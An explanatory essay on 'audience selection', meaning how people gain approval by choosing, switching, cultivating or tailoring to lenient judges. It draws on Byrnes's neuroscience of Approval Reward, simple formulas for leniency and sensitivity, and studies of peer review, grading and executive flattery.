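# Audience selection: seeking praise from those who are easiest to please

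## The desire for approval and what triggers it

Audience selection means gaining approval by changing who gives it, or whose approval counts, instead of improving one's conduct. Suppose an employee who writes reports has two colleagues willing to read drafts. One finds every weak argument and seldom praises anything, while the other is kind. After a few painful sessions with the demanding colleague, the employee shows drafts only to the kind one. The employee now hears that the reports are good, although they have not improved.

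The employee need not have planned any of this, and may sincerely believe that the kind colleague has more time. The case requires only some freedom to choose the approvers, meaning any people or systems whose approval someone seeks, and an approval drive, meaning a motivation satisfied by other people's perceived good opinion. This drive responds to the good opinion a person perceives, whether or not their work has earned it.

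Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, studies the brain to inform work on the safety of future AI. He has worked out a detailed explanation, in terms of reinforcement learning, of why a colleague's good opinion motivates people.

### Approval as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a learner receives a numerical score, called the reward, for its actions and learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring more reward over the long run. The reward function is the rule that sets the score. In a chess program, it might give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and the program has to find out for itself which moves lead to a win.

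Byrnes thinks the human brain learns in roughly this way and has a built-in reward function, in which pain counts against an action, eating when hungry counts in its favour, and dozens of other things count one way or the other. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains that reward in this sense is a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese sets off reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. A desire forms when whatever the animal or person was thinking of just before the signal comes to seem good in itself, and it lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward.

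Byrnes uses the term "Approval Reward" for a part of the brain's reward function that responds to how other people feel about us. He proposes that it comes from a single brain circuit, the "compassion / spite circuit". He sorts the circuit's output by whether we see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about us at the time.

| | The other person's mind is elsewhere | The other person is thinking about oneself |
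|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good | Approval Reward: their good feeling about oneself feels good |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

Approval Reward is strongest in face-to-face interaction. Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) describes the central case as an interaction with someone called Zoe, in which each person is paying attention to the other. The person interacting with Zoe finds it rewarding when Zoe seems to feel good and punishing when Zoe seems to feel bad. Over many such interactions, the person learns to want Zoe to like them and what they are doing.

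*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a mechanism for this. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and the way people move, and draw attention to whoever is there. For a fraction of a second, attention to one's own bodily feelings drops, so any feeling the brain represents in that moment is associated with the other person instead. For example, Zoe's smile calls up the learned concept of pleasure. The hypothalamus and brainstem have no information about Zoe, but they do have a signal for pleasure, so they register that somebody else is pleased. If Zoe counts as a friend, this triggers a reward.

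That sequence doesn't distinguish between Zoe being pleased with the person looking at her and Zoe being pleased about lunch. Byrnes argues that it doesn't need to. The detectors respond most strongly when somebody makes eye contact with a person, turns to face them or says "hey", and somebody doing that is nearly always thinking about that person. A circuit that responds to other people's feelings in general therefore trains a desire for others to feel good about oneself in particular.

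### Friends, idols and imagined admirers

Byrnes uses "friends and idols" to mean the people whose approval counts most, and the phrase covers two separate quantities in his circuit. The friend-or-enemy setting determines whether a person's pleasure is welcome, and an enemy's is not. The size of the effect depends on physiological arousal, which here means a jump in bodily alertness that lasts a fraction of a second when one notices a person. The jump is larger when more seems to be at stake in dealing with them. For example, Byrnes feels warmly towards both a neighbour and a boss, but he reacts much more strongly to what the boss seems to feel.

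He had earlier held that people crave approval in proportion to how much they like or admire the approver. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he argues that it depends instead on how high-stakes the approver seems, because a compliment from a boss one only mildly likes can still make one's day. A person can seem high-stakes because they have power over one's life, because one admires them, or even because they are tall. His nine-year-old constantly tries to make his parents laugh, yet barely cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. In another of his examples, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

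This weight can be called regard, meaning how much someone respects or cares about an approver, and so how much they value that approver's praise. If regard simply followed liking, the employee would value the kind colleague's praise most, and it would also be the easiest to get. If regard follows stakes, and the demanding colleague is senior or formidable, the employee has given up rare praise that matters a lot to them for frequent praise that matters less. Byrnes's theory alone does not settle whether that difference is big enough to put people off easy praise, which is an empirical question.

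A person can feel the reward of approval even when the approver is absent. Byrnes explains this by comparison with a fear of spiders. A brain can have an innate detector for a large spider in view, but not for the knowledge that one is somewhere behind the sofa. If the detector were the only source of punishment, closing one's eyes would bring relief, and the brain would soon learn that unseen spiders are fine. So, he argues, the brain also learns to predict its own innate reactions, and a strong enough prediction can set off the real reaction. Thoughts can trigger rewards in the same way, so someone who realises that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment feels the pleasure on realising it.

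Imagined approval is much weaker than real approval, but it is available at any moment and takes no effort. Byrnes guesses that a typical person turns their attention to how others see them perhaps 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and he identifies the small pleasure this brings as pride. His best evidence comes from his own experience. When someone important to him compliments a blog post, he feels an urge to reread it, and he thinks he is picturing that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

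Since the approver can be imaginary, it can also be dead or fictional. Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”* (2026) describes Alex, who takes pride in his honesty because he admires Hugh, who prizes it. Alex could perhaps trick Hugh into thinking him honest. But while considering the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, and that counts against the plan before the real Hugh knows anything. Only Alex's beliefs about what Hugh thinks matter here. Similarly, the employee who sends no drafts to a demanding colleague may still imagine that colleague wincing at each lazy paragraph, or may learn to picture the kind colleague instead.

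### How much of this has evidence behind it

Nobody has observed this circuit, which remains a hypothesis. Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, scientists have not yet identified the relevant groups of neurons, and he guesses that they are among the hundreds of little-studied cell groups in the hypothalamus. He also says he becomes less confident as his argument moves from general principles to this particular circuit. In the abstract of the preprint edition, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he offers only to "sketch an answer", and he still calls the circuit "putative" in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), where he considers building something similar into an AI.

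Brain research supports the idea that the brain treats approval as a reward. According to the review *Seven computations of the social brain* (2021), being liked, having a good reputation and having one's advice accepted in a laboratory game all raise activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to food and money. Expecting approval seems to have a similar effect. In the brain-imaging experiment *Examining the value of body gestures in social reward contexts* (2020), the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum, was more active while participants waited for approving gestures than while they waited for neutral control feedback. *The Effects of Social Feedback Through the “Like” Feature on Brain Activity* (2025), a systematic review, lists the striatum among the regions that respond to receiving a "like" on social media, along with the ventral tegmental area,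 a source of dopamine.

These results fit Byrnes's account, but they would fit almost any account in which approval is rewarding. The striatum is part of what he calls the learning part of the brain, while the innate circuit he proposes would be in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophy paper, offers a rival account of where the reward comes from. It agrees that approval and disapproval work as reinforcement and punishment, and gives two reasons why evolution would favour creatures that respond to them. The first is that disapproval can teach people to avoid a mistake before they suffer its consequences. A child who hears "no" learns about the poisonous mushroom without eating it, and a farmer who sees a neighbour frown need not wait a year for the crop to fail. The second is reputation, which may be nearly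 the only asset a person has in a mobile foraging band. But on this view people come to find approval rewarding through general-purpose learning in the right social surroundings, with no special circuit. Byrnes doubts that this kind of learning would last on its own, since a desire fades when it stops predicting reward. If the desire for approval is purely learned, it ought to weaken towards people who have nothing else to offer, while an innate desire could survive on praise alone.

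Testing Byrnes's version will be hard. A reader of *Social drives 1* suggested experiments, including one that would record people's facial muscles while they switched between thinking about a rival's admirable and blameworthy sides. Byrnes candidly replied that he could easily explain either outcome, which is a weakness of his account. For now, the case for the circuit rests mostly on how well it fits everyday experience and what neuroscientists know about the rest of the brain.

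### When disapproval does not hurt

Byrnes's account also implies that disapproval can fail to register, and he lists five ways this can happen. He explains them most fully for sympathy, where they describe how someone can be unmoved by another person's suffering, and he also applies them to approval. They apply to the employee and the demanding colleague as follows.

1. The employee does not think about the colleague at all.
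2. The employee does think about the colleague, but in a way that does not set off the gut sense of dealing with a person. The criticism might come to feel like the output of a spell-checker.
3. The employee sees the colleague as an enemy, so that the colleague's displeasure no longer stings and may even please.
4. The employee sees the colleague as unimportant. The displeasure still registers, but faintly.
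5. The employee believes that the colleague likes the work, when in fact the colleague does not.

Each of these interferes with a different step in the proposed circuit. The innate detectors have no effect without the right kind of attention. Enmity reverses the response, low stakes weaken it, and a misreading gives the circuit the wrong emotion as input.

Byrnes adds that people have a motive to bring these conditions about. Disapproval from someone who matters is unpleasant, so anything that reliably ends the feeling becomes attractive. Fixing the report would end it, but so would deciding that the colleague is a pedant, or jealous, or out of touch with what clients want. People can reach such a conclusion through motivated reasoning without noticing. This is audience selection inside one's own head, since the colleague's opinion no longer counts even if they still read every draft. Byrnes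 also describes outward versions, such as finding new friends or keeping flunkies.

He treats this motive as one of several and does not say how strong it is. In the case of sympathy, he thinks the real puzzle is why people ever attend to a suffering friend, given how easy it is to look away. Part of his answer is that people take pride in being compassionate, and that anxiety keeps drawing their attention back to whatever is worrying them. Pride and anxiety plausibly also limit how much people avoid criticism. Many people admire those who take criticism well and would like to be one of them, and many have lain awake over a single harsh comment.

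### Leniency and sensitivity

The employee's two colleagues differ in kindness, but "kind" and "demanding" each run together two things that a simple formula can separate. Let *q* stand for the quality of the conduct, in this case the draft, and *a* for the approval that an approver gives it. Then

*a* = *b* + *s*·*q* + noise.

Leniency, *b*, is the approval that this approver gives regardless of quality. Sensitivity, *s*, is how much approval rises when quality rises by one unit. Noise covers everything else, such as the approver's mood or a bad night's sleep, and averages out to zero. Comparing leniency requires a fixed starting point for quality, so *q* runs from 0 for a worthless draft to 10 for an excellent one, and *b* is the average approval for a worthless draft.

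Now take two invented approvers. Ines is warm and reads closely, with *b* = 4 and *s* = 1. Viktor is cold and skims, with *b* = 1 and *s* = 0.25. Leaving noise aside, they respond to a poor draft and a good one like this:

| | Poor draft (*q* = 2) | Good draft (*q* = 8) | Gain from improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Viktor | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Ines is a much more pleasant reader than Viktor, and she is also four times as responsive to the quality of the work. Viktor hardly distinguishes a good draft from a poor one, though his coldness could easily pass for high standards. An employee who switches from Viktor to Ines is engaging in audience selection, because the same report gets more approval. The employee also has more reason than before to write a better report. If Ines's sensitivity to quality were near zero, the employee would still get more approval but would have no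 added reason to improve the work.

Approval Reward, as Byrnes describes it, responds to *a* as the person perceives it, weighted by regard. Quality affects the reward only through *s*. Approval may have become worth caring about because it taught people things with little effort, and those lessons also depend on *s*: a farmer learns nothing from a neighbour who frowns at every technique. Yet the reward feels the same whether it came from a high *b* or from good work shown to a sensitive judge.

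The employee also can't tell the two apart from a single verdict. An approval of 6 might come from Ines reading a poor draft, or from someone who gives everything a 6. To find out, the employee would have to show the same reader drafts of clearly different quality and see whether the approval changes, repeating this several times because the responses are noisy. Someone whose drafts are always about equally good can't learn from the verdicts alone whether a generous reader is also discerning.

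## Choosing, switching, cultivating and tailoring to an audience

The table lists four ways the employee with two colleagues can get kinder verdicts, including walking to a different office. Each brings more approval for a draft that is no better, and each acts differently on the formula *a* = *b* + *s*·*q* + noise, where *b* is a reader's leniency, *s* is the reader's sensitivity and *q* is the quality of the draft.

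| Route | What the employee does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Asks around before showing anyone a draft, and picks the reader with the kindest reputation | *b* is high from the start |
| Switching | Shows a draft to the demanding colleague, dislikes the criticism and takes the next draft elsewhere | One reader's *b* and *s* replace another's |
| Cultivating | Stays with the demanding colleague, but brings coffee and compliments until the colleague softens | The same reader's *b* rises |
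| Tailoring | Learns that the colleague wants the firm to expand abroad, and writes a report recommending it | Neither *b* nor *s*; the draft moves towards the reader's opinions |

### Choosing and switching

Scientists often get to choose some of their own judges. Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers, the fellow scientists who advise the editor on whether to publish. *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,965 manuscripts submitted to the neuroscience section of PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012, when the journal required such suggestions. The editor could invite the suggested people or find others. The journal accepted 89% of manuscripts when all the reviewers came from the authors' list, and 67% when the editor had found them all.

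To check whether better manuscripts happened to get the suggested reviewers, Acuna and colleagues compared the two kinds of reviewer on the same manuscript. The suggested reviewers were still more favourable, by about a fifth of a step on the scale from rejection through major and minor revision to acceptance. Across different manuscripts the gap was over a third of a step, so differences between manuscripts probably explain some of that gap but not all of it.

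Authors could also name reviewers they did not want. Editors rarely invited these people, but on the 42 manuscripts that allow a comparison, the unwanted reviewers scored the work about 0.8 of a step lower than the other reviewers the editor chose. Authors evidently have a good idea of who will be hard on them, though the data do not show whether those reviewers had high standards or held a grudge.

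People switch audiences after their current one has disapproved. In Byrnes's example, if his friends disapproved of his interests, he would find it unpleasant to talk to them about those interests, so he probably wouldn't. They would still be his friends at first, but he might eventually fall out of touch with them and make new friends who think his interests are cool. This can happen without anyone setting out to find easy praise, because each step removes something unpleasant or adds something pleasant.

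People can switch to a lenient audience without knowing who is lenient. Someone who leaves whoever criticises them and stays with whoever praises them will tend to end up among lenient people, because lenient people seldom criticise them. They will also leave some good judges over a harsh verdict that was only a random error.

Byrnes's example is not a pure case, however. An interest in model railways isn't good or bad in the way that work is, so there may be no *q* that the old friends were judging. People who seek out others with the same tastes get more approval without escaping any standard they ought to have met.

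### Cultivating

A small treat can make people judge more generously. In *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 118 medical students into 20 groups for a session on emergency medicine. Ten groups had free access to 500 grams of chocolate cookies and ten had none. The teachers, content and course material were the same for all groups. The students with cookies gave higher ratings to the teachers (113.4 points against 109.2), the course as a whole (224.5 against 217.2) and the course material.

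The effect on the overall score was only about 3%, but universities use such scores in hiring and in dividing up funds, where small differences can matter. The result suggests that cookies raise *b*, but the trial cannot rule out a change in *s* because it tested only one level of teaching quality. Separating the two effects would also require a badly taught session with cookies.

Cultivation fits the idea of changing who approves only loosely, because the same person is still judging. It counts as audience selection here because the agent gains a more lenient approver without improving their own conduct. It makes little difference whether the agent found a lenient person or made an existing judge more lenient.

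### Tailoring

Tailoring means keeping the same approver and changing what one says or shows to fit that approver's known views. Representing it takes one more term in the formula:

*a* = *b* + *s*·*q* + *t*·*m* + noise.

Here *m* is how closely the draft matches the reader's opinions, and *t* is how much approval the reader gives for a match. Audience selection changes the reader's own traits, *b*, *s* and *t*, either in the same reader or by finding another. Tailoring changes *m*, which is a feature of the draft. Like audience selection, it raises approval without improving quality, but it changes what the employee writes and leaves the audience the same, so it is more a close relative of audience selection than a case of it. Finding a kinder reader lets an employee keep writing exactly what they believe, which tailoring does not.

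*Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) studied tailoring in a laboratory experiment that simulated a small workplace. Three workers performed a task, and a manager decided which of them got the higher payment. Everyone had already stated opinions on topics in art and public policy. In one version of the experiment, the workers learned the manager's opinion and could revise their own before the manager saw it. A majority revised theirs. Workers who had performed worse moved their opinions further towards the manager's, while those who cared more about their opinions moved them less.

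Workers benefited from tailoring their opinions to their managers' views. Most managers rewarded the best performers, but managers also favoured workers who agreed with them. Managers gave agreement less weight when they knew that workers could have revised their opinions, so *t* seems to fall when a judge suspects tailoring. Robin and colleagues then tied the managers' pay to the workers' output. This led managers to give performance more weight, but the workers tailored their opinions as much as before.

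A judge doesn't have to be vain to reward agreement. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how a firm can end up doing so when it only wants its employees to work hard. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a design, but has only a rough idea of it. An employee can investigate, and the harder they work, the more accurate their estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's estimate only by how close it is to the boss's own.

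Rewarding employees for estimates close to the boss's encourages work, because a careful estimate will usually be closer than a careless one. But an employee who can guess the boss's figure can do even better by shading the answer towards it. Prendergast concludes that firms may sometimes do best to give up incentive pay, so that workers still have reason to be honest.

### The leader and the flunkies

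Byrnes also gives two reasons why powerful people surround themselves with flunkies. First, powerful people can choose their company, and flunkies are pleasant to be around. Second, underlings have approval drives too, which respond most strongly to important people, so someone who was frank at first can turn into a flunky. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent-minded, but the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt an unusually strong urge to please and impress them right away.

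A company's board of directors oversees the chief executive and helps decide the chief executive's pay, so a chief executive who influences board appointments is helping to choose the judges. *Who Shall Govern?* (Westphal and Zajac, 1995) found that new directors tended to resemble the chief executive demographically when the chief executive was more powerful than the board, and to resemble the existing board when the board was more powerful. Greater similarity between the board and the chief executive went with more generous pay for the chief executive. Directors who resemble the chief executive are not necessarily more lenient, and people may pick others like themselves without thinking of pay, but these results are what one would expect if leaders were selecting easier judges.

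Subordinates adapt too. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed chief executives, other top managers and board members of American companies. Chief executives received more flattery and agreement when they had higher social status than their colleagues, measured by board seats, elite degrees and club memberships. According to Social Science Space (2013), colleagues admitted to giving an average of 3.64 compliments over twelve months that slightly exaggerated the chief executive's strategic insight.

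Chief executives seem to have believed the praise. Those who received more of it rated their own judgement and leadership further above their colleagues' ratings, and they were less likely to change strategy when the company was doing badly. Further analyses by Park and colleagues suggest that this persistence may eventually raise a chief executive's chance of dismissal.

Park and colleagues explain the flattery by career interest, since a well-connected chief executive can help a subordinate to a board seat or a raise. Their study does not establish that an approval drive turned these colleagues into flatterers. One version of the laboratory workplace helps separate the two motives. Robin and colleagues assigned the payments at random, so that agreeing with the manager earned nothing. Some workers still moved towards the manager's opinion, but much less than when the manager controlled the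 money. This result is consistent with Byrnes's explanation. The pull he describes may be much stronger outside the laboratory, because a stranger playing the manager is a poor substitute for a famous person one admires.

A leader who replaces flunkies with frank people has dealt only with selection. The new people will feel the same pull to flatter and see the same career advantages in it.

Leaders do not always welcome flatterers. In an interview published by the Kellogg School of Management (2012), a researcher explains that powerful people doubt whether kind treatment is sincere and tend to rely on relationships that predate their power. His example is the basketball player LeBron James, who took advice from his high-school friends. Leaders who keep flatterers around can also lose approval from others. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) found across studies with 4,612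 participants that observers often think a leader who grants favours to flatterers has naively fallen for the flattery.

### Similar behaviour

People who conform match their opinions or conduct to those of the people around them. They can do this without changing audience, so conformity alone is not audience selection, but one often follows the other. Byrnes thinks people who see themselves as rebels are almost always following norms they got from somewhere else, perhaps from film characters or historical figures. Such people have changed audience and then conformed to the new one.

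Flattery can make an audience more lenient. Park and colleagues describe two reasons why it works: people like those who seem to think highly of them, and they feel obliged to return a compliment. But an employee may flatter a manager purely to get a promotion. If the employee would be just as content with a promotion from a manager who privately despised them, the flattery has little to do with the approval drive.

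Honest persuasion is harder to distinguish from cultivation, because both make the same judge more favourable. Suppose the demanding colleague dismisses a paragraph as guesswork, and the employee points to the sound data behind it. The colleague's approval rises because they can now see that the paragraph was already good. If it really were guesswork, the same explanation would not help, but cultivating the colleague with coffee and compliments would work just as well.

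Unlike audience selection, self-deception requires a false belief. The employee who wrongly believes that the demanding colleague likes the draft has not changed who approves or whose approval counts. Someone who selects an audience can know that a reader is easy to please and still enjoy the praise. The two can overlap, as when an employee decides that a critic is a fool through the motivated reasoning that *Social drives 1* describes.

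Tampering with the reward signal would bypass other people. A drug or an electrode might produce the pleasure of approval without anyone approving, or the person even imagining that someone did. Imagined approval, which Byrnes treats as a normal source of reward, is a borderline case. He mentions in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that some people write themselves into fan fiction and have the hero compliment them. This is still a sort of audience selection because the pleasure depends on picturing someone who approves, although the writer controls everything the admirer thinks.

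### Two tests

Changing judges is often innocent, so it would help to have some way of recognising the suspicious cases. Two questions do much of the work:

- **The praise test:** would the agent have switched if the first judge had praised the same work?
- **The bad-work test:** does the new judge's approval still fall when the work gets worse?

The praise test checks whether criticism caused the switch. If the employee would have switched anyway because the colleague was moving to another department, the criticism was not the reason. For the new audience, the bad-work test checks whether approval still depends on quality. If it doesn't, the agent has lost both a source of information and a reason to improve.

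The praise test and the bad-work test can disagree. An employee might leave Viktor, who is cold and careless, for Ines, who is warm and attentive. The employee would have stayed if Viktor had been generous with praise, so the praise test suggests audience selection. But Ines does far better than Viktor on the bad-work test, so the employee has found a better judge even though the motive was comfort.

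A suspicious result on the praise test is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Few people leave a judge for praising them carelessly, so almost everyone who leaves a careless judge does so after a verdict they disliked. A harsh verdict on work that one has good reason to think is sound is also evidence about the judge. The praise test is hard to run, too, because nobody can observe what one person would have done after a different verdict. A researcher would have to compare many people who did equally good work and received different verdicts by chance. The bad-work test is easier because it involves only the new judge.

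### Hard cases

The praise test cannot always separate a wish for admiration from a wish for safety. For example, a dissident leaves an intolerant town for a city where people share their politics, but would have stayed if the town had approved of their views. The test points to audience selection, but the town's disapproval may have come with threats or the loss of a job, and approval would have removed those too.

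The bad-work test is hard to apply here for a different reason, which is that the town and the city disagree about what bad conduct is. The town considers the dissent itself a fault. The test works better on conduct that both would condemn, such as lying about an opponent. If the dissident's new friends object to such a lie, their approval still depends on how the dissident behaves, but it doesn't if they cheer anything said against the town. Either way, the dissident may have been right to leave.

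A patient who seeks a second opinion after bad news would often not have sought one after good news. This can be sensible, even though it looks suspicious on the praise test, because bad news may lead to dangerous surgery and good news only to another appointment. The second doctor will probably also pass the bad-work test, since a competent doctor gives worse news to sicker patients.

A patient who keeps seeing doctors until one gives the answer they want is more likely to be misled. Suppose each doctor has a 20% chance of wrongly telling this patient that surgery is unnecessary, and the doctors' errors are independent. With three doctors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Each doctor's advice depends on the patient's condition, but the search as a whole is lenient because the patient keeps the favourable opinion and discards the rest. The bad-work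 test should therefore apply to the whole search. A patient who decides beforehand to see three doctors, and gives weight to all three opinions, avoids most of the problem.

A scholar who sends a paper straight to a specialist journal has no first judge, so the praise test becomes whether the scholar would still choose this journal if its reviewers were as harsh as those elsewhere. Often both expertise and sympathy played a part in the choice. Specialists may catch errors that a general reader would miss, which raises *s*, and they may also think the topic more important than other people do, which raises *b*.

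The evidence on reviewers suggested by authors leaves the same uncertainty. In the PLOS ONE data, those reviewers had a somewhat higher *h*-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. They were still more lenient after Acuna and colleagues controlled for this. Editors rated their reviews slightly lower in quality, but the editors knew who had suggested each reviewer and may have favoured their own choices.

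*Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* (2015) found that, in two of its three journals, recommendations from reviewers the author had not suggested better predicted whether the paper was accepted than recommendations from those the author had suggested. This could mean that the suggested reviewers were less sensitive to quality, or only that editors gave their recommendations less weight. Deciding between these explanations would require a measure of the papers' quality that did not come from the reviewers or editors.

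An artist who leaves hostile critics for an admiring public would presumably have stayed if the reviews had been good. But the standard of quality is in dispute here, and the critics may be applying one the artist has deliberately abandoned. The artist can still try the bad-work test with pieces they privately consider failures. If the new public likes those less, its enthusiasm is some evidence of quality. A public new to the style might need a few years to tell the good pieces from the bad, so an early failure on this test is not conclusive.

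The old critics should also be judged by whether their reactions distinguish better pieces from worse ones. If they would have panned anything in the new style, their hostility didn't help the artist tell which pieces were better, and the artist can ignore them without losing anything useful. But if the new admirers love every piece equally, the artist gets a lot of pleasure from their praise and still has nobody to learn from.

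## When an easier judge pays more than better work

So far we have assumed that the employee hands over the same draft regardless of the reader. In practice, people adjust their work to its reader, and they have little reason to work hard for one who hardly notices quality. Adding the burden of effort to the formula shows how much an easier judge can be worth to the employee and how that judge affects the work.

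### Effort and the soft judge

Let *e* stand for the employee's effort, and suppose that effort turns directly into quality, so that *q* = *e*. Each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the one before, which a cost of *e*²/2 captures. Leaving noise aside, the employee wants the largest possible value of approval minus cost:

*b* + *s*·*e* − *e*²/2.

A little more effort brings in approval at the rate *s* and costs the employee at the rate *e*. Working harder therefore pays as long as *e* is below *s*, and the best effort is *e* = *s*. Now compare a strict judge, with *b* = 0 and *s* = 1, and a soft judge, with *b* = 3 and *s* = 0.2. (The units are arbitrary and do not match the 0-to-10 scale used for Ines and Viktor.)

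| | Strict judge | Soft judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort, and so quality | 1 | 0.2 |
| Approval | 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.04 |
| Cost of effort | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Approval minus cost | 0.5 | 3.02 |

Moving to the soft judge triples the employee's approval while the quality of the work falls by four fifths. Audience selection can therefore make conduct worse as well as remove the need to improve it.

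Substituting *e* = *s* into the expression gives a judge's total value to the employee as *b* + *s*²/2. Leniency adds its full amount to this value and sensitivity adds half its square, but the quality of the work depends only on sensitivity. The employee would have preferred the soft judge at any leniency above 0.48, well below the actual 3.

Leniency does damage here only when the judge is also insensitive. If *b* rises and *s* stays the same, the best level of effort does not change. But lenient judges are often insensitive on any scale with a top mark. A teacher who gives a worthless essay a B, for example, can reward a better one only with the steps between B and A.

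The example also assumes that the employee cares only about this judge's approval. Someone who takes pride in a report, or expects a client to find the mistakes, will put in more than 0.2. The example also treats all praise as equally valuable, but the soft judge remains the better choice until the employee values that judge's praise at about a sixth of the strict judge's.

Wellesley College, a women's college near Boston, has tried something close to this experiment. From autumn 2014, the transcripts of first-semester students showed only a pass or a fail, and any grade from A to D counted as a pass. Instructors still recorded letter grades, which the students saw privately. *Making the (Letter) Grade* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2022) compared students who arrived just before and just after the change, and found that first-semester letter grades fell by 0.13 points on a scale where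 a full letter is worth 1.

Students taking harder courses explained less than 0.01 of the drop. Worse teaching is also an unlikely cause, because first-semester students slipped relative to older students in the same classrooms. Butcher and her colleagues concluded that the students were probably making less effort. They had no direct measure of effort, but teachers in a later survey described poorer attendance and preparation.

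The change also made strict judges more attractive. Science and mathematics departments at Wellesley grade harder than most others, and their share of first-semester courses rose from 25% to about 30%. Students may have been avoiding these courses to protect their transcripts, although their advisers may also have encouraged them to explore.

### How far it pays to search

The employee in the example already knew a soft judge. Others have to look for one. Suppose that leniency varies among the available judges along a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the judges are otherwise alike. Someone who can find out how lenient each judge is will pick the most lenient, who on average sits this far above the mean:

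| Judges to choose from | Leniency of the softest, above average | Gain per added judge since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.01 |

The difference in leniency between two such judges follows a normal distribution with standard deviation √2, and its average size is 2/√π, or about 1.13. The softer judge is on average half that distance, about 0.56, above the midpoint. If leniency is measured in the same units as in the effort example, choosing the softer of two judges gains the employee slightly more than the 0.5 they could gain by doing their best work for the strict judge.

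The gain from each extra judge then falls quickly. An eleventh judge has only a one-in-eleven chance of being softer than all of the first ten, and will usually be only slightly softer, because the bell curve thins out so fast. Going from ten judges to a hundred adds about as much as going from two to ten. If sounding out each judge reduced the approval gained by 0.05 units, someone who had to choose the number in advance would do best with ten.

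How much judges differ matters more than how many there are. Every figure in the table is proportional to the standard deviation, so if a shared marking scheme cut the standard deviation to 0.1, the most lenient of a hundred judges would be only 0.25 above average. Choosing the more lenient of two judges who follow no common standard gains more than twice that.

Often nobody knows in advance who is lenient, so a person can only collect verdicts. If ten judges are equally lenient but their verdicts vary at random, again with a standard deviation of 1, someone who shows all ten the same draft and keeps the best verdict gains 1.54 on average, as in the table. But that verdict was high only by chance, so the same judge will on average give the next draft an ordinary score.

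Real judges' verdicts vary because of both leniency and random noise. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten judges' verdicts will be about 2.18 above the mean. Half of that is luck, so the same judge's next verdict on work of the same quality will on average be only 1.09 above the mean.

Someone who knows a lenient judge can keep getting favorable verdicts without searching further, while someone who relies on luck has to search again every time. If only one verdict out of ten is favorable, they also have to hide the other nine, because anyone who saw all ten could average them or combine them some other way. Requiring people to reveal every verdict therefore helps against those who report only their lucky ones, but it does little about a judge known to be lenient, who may be the only one they asked.

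Collecting lucky verdicts also affects conduct differently. If the judges are equally sensitive to quality and the noise is simply added to their verdicts, the best verdict still rises with the quality of the draft, so the person has the same reason to work as before. In this simple model, the practice misleads anyone who relies on the verdicts but doesn't make the work worse.

### Students and lenient courses

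In April 1996, Cornell University's faculty senate voted to publish the median grade in each course online and on students' transcripts. The senate hoped this would encourage students to take courses with low medians, since employers would see that a B- in a hard course was a good result. But for years the university published the medians only online, so students could look up which courses were graded leniently, and employers couldn't tell from a transcript.

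Accounts of the experiment date its start to 1996, 1997 or 1998. The vote was in 1996. Bar and Zussman (2005), in *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*, estimated from computer file records that the first medians, for spring 1997, appeared online towards the end of that year. From 1998, students could therefore use them to choose courses. *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009) also dates the online reports to 1998.

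Bar and Zussman used more than 800,000 records, each covering one student in one course, from Cornell's College of Arts and Sciences between 1990 and 2004. Before 1998, they found no detectable link between a course's previous median grade and its enrolment. From 1998 on, courses with a previous median one full point higher, such as an A instead of a B, had 18% more students, and about 45% more in economics. The website's traffic fits this account, with about 48 visits a day at ordinary times and 103 while students were signing up for the next semester's courses.

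The 18% applies to courses above the introductory level that ran once a year and had at least ten students. When Bar and Zussman added smaller courses and those that ran every semester, the effect became too small to detect. They had expected this, because the university did not publish medians for the small courses and many of the every-semester courses were compulsory. Still, 18% is too high for the college as a whole. A high median could also be a sign of good teaching. The timing of the change suggests that students were using the published grades, but it doesn't show whether they took a high median to mean easy grading or good teaching.

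The most able students were less drawn to lenient courses. When a course's median was one point higher, the share of its students with top-quarter scores on the SAT, an admissions test, was 4.5 percentage points lower (the average share was 35%). Usable test scores were available only from 1999, so this comparison cannot show whether the most able students behaved differently before the medians went online.

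Bar and Zussman's model gives a reason for the difference. In it, the best student in every course gets the top grade, which they set at 1. A student's rank *r* runs from 0 at the bottom of the class to 1 at the top, and a course with median *M* awards the grade

(2*M* − 1) + 2(1 − *M*)·*r*.

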